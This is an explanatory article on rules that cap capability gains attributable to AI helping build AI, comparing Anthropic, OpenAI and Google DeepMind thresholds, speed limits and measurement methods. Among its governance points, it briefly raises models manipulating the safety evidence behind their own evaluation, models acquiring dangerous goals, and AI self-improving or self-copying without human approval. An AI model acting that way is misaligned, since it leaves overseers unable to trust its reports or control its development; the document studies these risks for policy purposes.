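# Thresholds on capability gains attributable to AI research assistance

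## What a threshold on AI-attributable gains is

A threshold on AI-attributable gains is a rule that lets a company use its existing AI systems to help build new ones until that help accounts for more than a set amount of improvement in what the new systems can do. Beyond that amount, the rule requires a response, such as a pause, tighter security or a report to a regulator. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of the American company that makes the Claude models, contains a threshold of roughly this kind, based on a doubling in the pace of progress. In November 2026 the company declared in its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

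### Where a new model comes from

The systems in question are large models, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer makes one by running a very large body of text through a network of adjustable numbers and nudging the numbers until the network predicts the text well. A second stage, post-training, turns that raw predictor into something useful through feedback and practice on set tasks.

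All this takes computing power (compute), data, ideas and engineering. Specialised chips run the final training run and the many smaller experiments that come before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model lists the data as text from the public web, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which other models generated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide who gets the chips. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and ways to improve efficiency, and build the simulated environments in which models practise.

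These inputs multiply one another. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as training compute times accumulated improvements in method, a product researchers call effective compute. Those improvements depend on chips as well as researchers' labour, because every idea needs testing.

AI now contributes to most of this work. AI research assistance means work by AI systems that goes into developing other AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments or proposing ideas. The contribution is most visible in code. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, and over that summer the average engineer added more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the company's prospectus. Anthropic's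 *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share before February 2025 in the low single digits. Models also filter training data and grade other models' answers. One employee of a leading developer told the Georgetown workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than one person could have built.

Lines of code are a poor guide to progress. When the multiple stood at 8, in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, and the multiple of 45 deserves more suspicion. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that coding is only part of a researcher's job, but calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, the eightfold figure still implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher got done. As of mid-2026, people still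 chose the goals. Anthropic said Claude could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out an experiment that someone else had specified, but fell well short of them at judging which goals to pursue. By September, the company credited Claude with "leading" about a quarter of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

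### The rule in schematic form

Stripped down, the rule is that a developer may use AI research assistance unless the capability gain attributable to it exceeds *T*. A capability gain is the difference in measured ability between a model and its predecessors. Attribution is the judgment of how much of that gain is due to AI research assistance and how much to people, computing power or data. Write *C* for the new model's score on some scale of ability, and *C*₀ for the score the developer would have reached without AI research assistance. The developer keeps to the rule as long as

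*C* − *C*₀ ≤ *T*.

Testers can measure *C* by examining the finished model, but they cannot measure *C*₀ this way because it describes a model nobody built. That model exists only in the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI research assistance and with everything else as specified.

After a routine software upgrade at Anthropic, training jobs started to crash by the tens of thousands. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Without Claude, an engineer would presumably have found the same setting later in the week, and the jobs would have finished with the same results a couple of days late. If *C* is the score of the finished model, the gain attributable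 to Claude is therefore zero, but if *C* is the company's best score on a given date, the gain is the improvement in that score from two days of training.

The words "as specified" matter because the size of the gain depends on the counterfactual. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic classes this as work that would not have happened otherwise. Claude saved four years if the comparison is with an engineer making the same fixes, but if the comparison is with what Anthropic would actually have done, the gain is a set of repairs that had not been worth an engineer's time. If a rule doesn't specify the counterfactual, a developer can pick whichever comparison suits it.

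### Two simpler rules

A lawmaker could avoid using *C*₀ by banning AI research assistance outright or by capping a model's total capability, whatever produced it. Suppose that the last model scored 100 on some index, the cap is 130 and *T* is 10. These numbers and the three projects below are invented.

| Project | New score (*C*) | Score without AI help (*C*₀) | Ban | Cap at 130 | Threshold of 10 |
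|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant fixes bugs in the data-cleaning software | 108 | 107 | broken | kept | kept |
| People do all the research, with ten times the chips | 135 | 135 | kept | broken | kept |
| AI agents work out a better training method | 125 | 108 | broken | kept | broken |

The ban has a big advantage for inspectors, who would need only to detect the use of AI, not measure its effect. But it covers too much. Every leading developer would immediately be in breach for its coding assistants, for the models that filter its data, and, in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, for the synthetic text in the training set. It is also unclear which tools would count as AI. Some of the observers whom Toner and colleagues describe see AI help as a mundane extension of existing software, comparable to spreadsheets or modern programming languages. On that view, a ban would stop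 a lot of harmless work. It would also do nothing about a developer with ten times as many chips.

A cap applies to that developer. It requires measuring a model's capability but not working out what caused it. It also directly addresses the harm that many people fear most, since a model that can break into a power company's network can do so whoever wrote the training code. However, a cap doesn't account for how fast capability is rising. The agents' new training method adds 17 points, more than half the distance from the last model to the cap, but the cap has no effect until a later model passes 130, perhaps by a wide margin. From then on, it stops every developer, including the one whose people do all their own research.

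The threshold on attributable gains allows the bug fixes and catches the new method. It also allows the 135-point model, so protecting against high capability itself requires a cap as well, and a lawmaker could enact both. Unless *T* applies to a period of time as well as to a single model, five successive models could each gain 9 points from AI and pass, leaving the developer 45 points ahead.

### Why AI's contribution matters more than its size suggests

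The case for taking on *C*₀ is that if AI speeds up the development of better AI, the better AI may speed it up further, creating a feedback loop. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 of an "intelligence explosion" that would follow the first machine smarter than a person. Participants in the Georgetown workshop in July 2025 broadly agreed that something like this was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was.

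Unlike extra chips or staff, AI research assistance can lead directly to further gains. Suppose a developer releases a new model every twelve months. If it buys more chips and the interval falls to eight months, any further cut takes another purchase. If the interval instead falls to eight months because the latest model helps with the research, the next model will be a better helper, and the interval after that might be five or six months without any new purchase. A threshold on total gains would not distinguish between these cases, so it would be triggered even if the gains came only from a new data centre. Better models also earn money, which buys chips, which train better models, but that loop depends on chip factories and power grids, which take years to build and are easy to observe.

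The loop may also die out. As researchers use up the easy ideas, the remaining ones take more work, and Cotra notes that AI's help therefore has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace of progress. One jump caused by AI shows that AI has become useful enough for the loop to be possible, which is the most an early warning can show. It does not establish that a second jump will follow.

Evidence that this stage has arrived became much stronger in November 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives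 METR's wide uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would keep the pace from rising further.

Toner and colleagues name two harms that could follow from such a loop. Faster progress leaves everyone less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond, and as AI does more of the research, the people nominally in charge understand less of it. The threshold addresses the first harm much better than the second. If AI agents did over nine tenths of the research at exactly the old human pace, the staff would lose track of how their models came about. But the gain over what a full human team would have achieved would be zero, so the developer could stay under *T* for years.

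### What anyone writing the rule has to settle

A threshold needs a way to measure the gains, and even a simple count of AI's work depends on what is included. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 was above 80 percent, while the company's leadership put it above 90 percent with scripts and experimental code included, as The Decoder reported. Capability is much vaguer than code, and METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, where Claude was already strongest.

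The size of an AI-attributable gain depends on the baseline. METR compared one year's pace with an earlier one, but that earlier pace was not free of AI help, because Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025. Anthropic's policy uses a baseline from further back, the fastest sustained progress the company made without significant AI contributions. A threshold of two also falls well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

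Applying such a threshold requires a judgment about what caused the gains. In April 2026, Anthropic found that the gains of Claude Mythos Preview were above the earlier trend but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. By November, METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration over the past year. The two judgments cover different periods and may both be right, but a regulator would have had to rule on each at the time.

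Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a developer that waits for proof will act late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, thought they probably had not. Anthropic announced a crossing in November, based on what it expected from future models. Forecasts avoid the delay but are hard to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

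Someone has to report the gain, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually close access and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. This reason is respectable, but it would apply to almost any report detailed enough to show how much of a gain AI had caused.

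## Thresholds already written or proposed

Anthropic first wrote a threshold for AI research into its safety policy in October 2024 and rewrote it in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds. All of these thresholds are voluntary, and none bans AI research assistance as such. Crossing one mostly obliges the company to tighten its security or to argue that its models are safe. OpenAI's upper level calls for a halt to development until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

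### Anthropic's doubling

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The test for this acceleration was whether Anthropic observed or projected the effective compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

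Anthropic quantified this by multiplying three estimates. Training compute for leading models had grown about 4.2 times a year over those six years. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year, and better post-training, by an informal guess, another factor of 3. The product is about 35, so two years of progress in one would be a 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, increase, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

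The test used the word "cause" but had no clause requiring that the gains be attributed to AI. If developers had increased training compute about 120-fold in a year while methods improved at their usual rate, effective compute would have grown a thousandfold without any help from AI. The test also applied to the world's most capable model, so Anthropic could have crossed its own threshold because a rival built a new data centre.

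At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from thieves other than states. It also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. At AI R&D-5, it had to protect the weights from states as well. Unless Anthropic could show that a model was unlikely to have reached a level, it would act as though the model had. A footnote let Anthropic lower these requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

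At first, Anthropic could rule out both levels simply by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. By February 2026, ruling out even the lower level, AI R&D-4, had become much harder. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced both levels.

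In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the 35-fold figure and set the threshold at the point where it determined that a model could bring about two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The definition now required the model to cause the speedup, but Anthropic gave no way to establish this. Readers also found the wording ambiguous, since it could mean that AI doubled either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. The second is a lower bar, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

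Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of April 2026, settled on measuring the pace at which models improve and set two separate ways to cross the threshold. One is a set of models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". For the second, it must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. This version was the first to state an attribution test, and it replaced a historical baseline with a counterfactual one.

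The change of baseline meant that a company could meet the April version's test of speed even if its models were improving no faster than before, which Anthropic decided it did not want. Suppose a company's best pace before AI help was 10 points a year on some index, but its researchers have since used up the easy ideas and would now manage only 5 on their own. If they still manage 10 with AI, that is double the counterfactual pace, so the company meets the test. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, requires the pace to be double the fastest the company has sustained without significant AI help, over at least three generations of models, as well as double the counterfactual. In the example, the company would now have to reach 20 points a year.

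Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes, the two may continue to cancel out. That is a fair reading of a steady pace, and past progress is easier to check than what progress would have been without AI. But under the July wording, a company could come to depend on AI for half or even nine tenths of its progress without crossing the threshold, as long as its overall pace stayed the same.

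It need only be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that part could be well under half. Anthropic must also think that the trend, if it continues, is likely to bring even greater acceleration, which is a higher standard of proof. In April the wording was only that it "could" do so.

Anthropic can also cross the threshold based on what it expects, even if no model has crossed it, as it did on November 10, 2026. Zinner noted that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Levels under the 2025 policy applied to particular models, whereas the threshold now applies mainly to the company's pace of progress. This matches the worry about a feedback loop more closely but leaves no single model for an outsider to test. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current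 policy on December 2.

### What Anthropic must do after crossing

Anthropic has changed the consequences of reaching a threshold as well as the definition. In its first policy, in 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

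Anthropic's own plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and public reports with outside review. Some of this does not depend on crossing the threshold, and Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026.

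The recommendations for the industry are far more demanding. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that no one, including a major state or the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves have not acquired dangerous goals. AI may have done much of the research behind that argument, so the developer should also account for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

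Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The first condition will rarely hold because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The second requires Anthropic to know a good deal about its rivals' safety work. In the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive, the policy does not require a delay.

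The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2025, Anthropic had to show that a crossing was unlikely, whereas the threshold now counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is. This matters in cases like July 2026, when METR thought a crossing was plausible but most of the researchers involved were inclined to think it had not happened. Under the older rule, Anthropic would have had to argue that its models were still below the threshold.

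Anthropic did slow down in November 2026, but through steps that are not on the policy's list. It paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. The newsletter post *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that chief executive Dario Amodei called such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

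### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a High and a Critical level for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would, compared with the help they had in 2024. This measures help to researchers, not how much the next model improves. A model could therefore reach High while the company's models kept improving at the old rate, if a limited supply of chips were slowing the research.

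OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires only stronger security controls, while the High level for biological and cyber abilities also requires safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI reasons that High self-improvement is a sign that acceleration may be starting, and that by then the company must have made real progress on the larger safety and security investments that the Critical level will require.

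OpenAI places a model at the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research and development, and gives two indicators of this. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the original step took about twenty. The faster pace must also be sustainable for several months. Three months at that pace would produce three new generations.

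Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must then have enough protection in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This is the strictest consequence in any of the company policies. It applies at a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold is twofold. The policy addresses attribution only by requiring that the model be "causing" the improvement, and OpenAI gives no method for separating the model's effect from that of new chips or staff. OpenAI's leadership decides, on the advice of an internal safety group.

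The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Reaching either level calls for stronger security and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For these levels, the safety case also covers large-scale use inside the company. The acceleration level is similar in form to Anthropic's, since both compare the pace of progress with a historical baseline and require that AI caused the speedup. But the framework doesn't quantify "substantially", so two honest assessors with the same data could disagree about whether Google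 had reached the level.

### Speed limits and waiting periods

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has proposed a threshold at three times the 2020–23 pace of software progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power). Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* starts from the premise that recent progress has already been very fast and that developers should proceed more slowly. If software progress tripled, testers would have four months to deal with progress that used to take a year.

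Measuring software alone removes part of the attribution problem, because a developer that only trains on more chips gets no closer to the threshold, but extra staff and extra chips for experiments also speed up software progress. The threefold threshold is also less permissive than it looks. At the growth rates behind Anthropic's 35-fold figure, tripling software progress while training compute grew as before would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, close to Anthropic's doubling.

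Forethought describes several protections, including a speed limit. The developer would work out how fast it could safely advance its models' overall capabilities under its current procedures, and commit not to go faster. It could break the limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a competitor that was demonstrably less cautious. Unlike a requirement for better security, a speed limit directly restricts the pace of progress, whatever is causing it. But it requires a defensible figure for the safe speed, which may be as hard to agree on as AI's share of the capability gain.

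A waiting period requires neither number. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI with ever less human involvement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one, and Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh explains that during those 14 days, Anthropic's staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research aimed at making future models more capable.

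The wait applies however the developer made the new model, so nobody has to estimate what people would have achieved without AI. It also adds proportionally more time as development cycles get shorter. Fourteen days adds about 4 percent to a one-year cycle and 50 percent to a four-week cycle. But the wait covers only the newest model, so developers can continue the research with older ones during that time. Someone also still has to measure capability to decide when a model is "significantly more capable".

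Other proposals use "pacing" more broadly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. That is closer to a cap with a timetable than to a threshold on AI's contribution. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, addresses AI research assistance directly in two guest posts. According to the introduction to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. The first post covers how seriously to take self-improvement and whether it justifies slowing down, and the second covers policy.

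### Laws and bills

GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all build on the kind of framework that Anthropic pioneered. None of them adopted Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of progress. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. The European act uses training compute to identify the general-purpose models presumed to pose the greatest risks. Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate documents, so its threshold on the pace of progress does not become binding simply because the company published it.

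Amodei's outline would go further than these laws. Besides the waiting period, it includes capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up. Neither measure depends on how much of a capability gain AI caused. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October 2026, and safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That month, Anthropic also said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

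### A red line without a number

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

The size of the gain doesn't matter under this rule. A model that could make a successor 1 percent better on its own would be prohibited, while a thousandfold improvement would be allowed if people approved it and took part. An inspector would need evidence of what the system can do unaided and records of who approved what, but no baseline. However, approval can become a formality. If AI agents do nearly all the research and an engineer signs off on results that nobody has time to understand, the developer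 still technically complies, however fast progress is. A threshold on gains would apply to that developer once progress had accelerated enough, which is a reason to have both.

### The texts compared

| Text | Quantity | Size | AI's part | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (March 2025) | Growth in effective compute of the world's most capable model | Two average years of 2018–24 progress in one, about 1,000-fold | No separate test | Security against states and an affirmative case |
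| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Progress that a model could bring about | Two years of 2018–24 progress in one | Implied, with no method | Company plans and reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Rate of progress in aggregate capabilities | Double the rate expected without significant AI help | Plausibly and substantially due to automation | As in version 3.0 |
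| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | As in version 3.1 | Double that rate and double the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help | As in version 3.1, with further acceleration likely | As in version 3.0 |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help to researchers | A strong mid-career engineer as assistant for each, against 2024 | Part of the definition | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator (April 2025) | Time per model generation | One fifth of the 2024 time, sustainable for several months | The model must cause it; no method | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
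| Google DeepMind, acceleration level (September 2025) | Rate of AI progress | Substantially above historical rates | The model's use must cause it | Stronger security and a safety case |
| Davidson's proposal | Rate of software progress | Three times the 2020–23 rate | Leaves out growth in training compute | Protective measures, such as a speed limit |
| Amodei's waiting period (November 2026) | Capability of the newest model | "Significantly more capable" | Irrelevant | 60 to 90 days' wait by law; 14 days at Anthropic |
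| Scientists' red line (March 2024) | Ability to self-copy or self-improve | Any | Must not act without human approval and assistance | Prohibition |

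## Measuring how much more capable a model is

Anthropic's 2025 threshold used effective compute. Its current one uses the pace of progress in "aggregate capabilities", which a developer can track with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). METR measures the length of tasks a model can finish. These measures tend to rise together over several years, but they can give completely different results over a single generation of models, which is the period a threshold usually concerns.

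### Effective compute

The formula for effective compute, with better methods counted from a reference date, is

effective compute = *F* × *A*.

*F* is the amount of arithmetic in the training run, and *A* is how many times as much compute the old method needs as the new one to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some score and the new method needs 100, *A* is 3. If the developer also trains the new model with three times the last model's compute, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. The new model should be about as good as one trained by the old method with nine times the last model's compute.

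"Performance" here usually means loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Loss falls in a regular way as networks get bigger and train on more text:

*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, *D* is the amount of training text, *L*₀ is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from past models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extended this formula to account for better methods by letting each unit of *N* and *D* count for more every year, at a steady exponential rate. They fitted it to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

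Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this is an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billionfold. But Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, probably because nobody in 2014 trained the old kind of model with anything close to 2023's computing power. They also warned that their method is unreliable over short periods, which is a serious problem for a threshold because a regulator wants to know about progress over the last year. The fastest rate of progress in their range is more than three times the slowest, so a doubling of the pace could fall within the uncertainty.

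### Why one multiplier may not exist

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7.

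The exception was the change from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes more compute for both. If that trend holds up to the compute of a leading model in 2023, the transformer's advantage is about 350-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 of about 3,360-fold for a model of that size, but perhaps only 20-fold for a very small one.

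The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the figures for large models depend heavily on how steeply the LSTM's results improve with scale. The exact multipliers may well be wrong, but the finding that the gain grows with scale is more secure, and it is enough to undermine the idea of a single *A*.

The measured gain also depends heavily on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts models trained on ever more compute. These models are transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their algorithmic efficiency rises 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. A developer could truthfully report either rate. A rule based on effective compute would therefore have to specify both the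 reference method and the scale of the comparison. Checking a tenfold gain directly at full scale would mean training an old-style model on ten times the compute of the new one, which no developer is likely to do.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* considers an extreme case in which better methods raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute. With compute at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. In this case, a huge improvement in methods due to AI might not increase capability for some time. The paper also suggests a less extreme reading of the evidence, in which developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up. If they had been short of chips, they might have looked for and found methods that work at a fixed scale.

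### What pretraining loss leaves out

After pretraining, a model practices set tasks through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a good result. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Models with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5, according to figures from Kaplan's post in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4.5 should be better than o3 because it has a lower loss, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

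Loss also doesn't measure gains from tools and thinking time. If a developer gives a model a web browser, or lets it work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, the model can do more, but its loss stays the same.

Compute-equivalent gain is an attempt to measure such improvements in terms of training compute. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without the improvement. If adding a tool raises a model's benchmark score as much as using five times the training compute would have, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gave the same benefit as increasing pretraining compute about tenfold. The factor of 3 a year for post-training in Anthropic's old 35-fold figure was a rough guess at this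 kind of quantity.

Compute-equivalent gain depends on the test. A model whose training data ends in March cannot name the winner of an April election, however much compute was used to train it, so the gain from a search tool on that question is infinite. On arithmetic problems, the gain may be zero. The measure also leaves out the cost of running the model, which is much higher for reasoning models. A rule that uses this measure should list the tasks that count and set a limit on the running cost for each.

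Despite these gaps, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his argument for a metric that can be compared across companies. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Loss has an advantage over most tests because no model predicts text perfectly, so there is nearly always room for improvement. But Kaplan objects that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, as oaoage reports.

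The measures can diverge widely. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 until then. Two capability indices, the ECI and METR's MCI, show no such acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

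A jump in loss may also have little to do with AI research assistance. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary human research with a delayed increase in compute. That account fits the timing of the break, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, the most dramatic recent jump on any of these measures came mostly from accumulated human research and delayed scaling.

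### How a capability index works

An index avoids some of these problems by measuring what finished models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. Half marks on a hard exam may be a better result than 90 percent on an easy one, and the scores of pupils who took both make it possible to convert between the two.

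For models, the calculation starts with a table of benchmark scores that has many gaps, because nobody has run every model on every test. Each model has one unknown number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The formula for the expected score is

score = σ(*s*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When *C* equals *D*, the model's expected score is 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score changes on either side. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and adjusted all the unknown numbers together until the expected scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The expected scores depend on the difference between *C* and *D*, not their absolute values, so the researchers also had to choose a zero and a unit, which they took from an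 old benchmark called WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year.

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2 scores 50 percent, one at 2.5 scores 73 percent, one at 3.5 scores 95 percent, and one at 4.5 scores 99 percent. The first half-unit of capability adds 23 points to the score, but the last full unit adds only 4. The benchmark has become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that their scores hardly differ even when their capabilities do.

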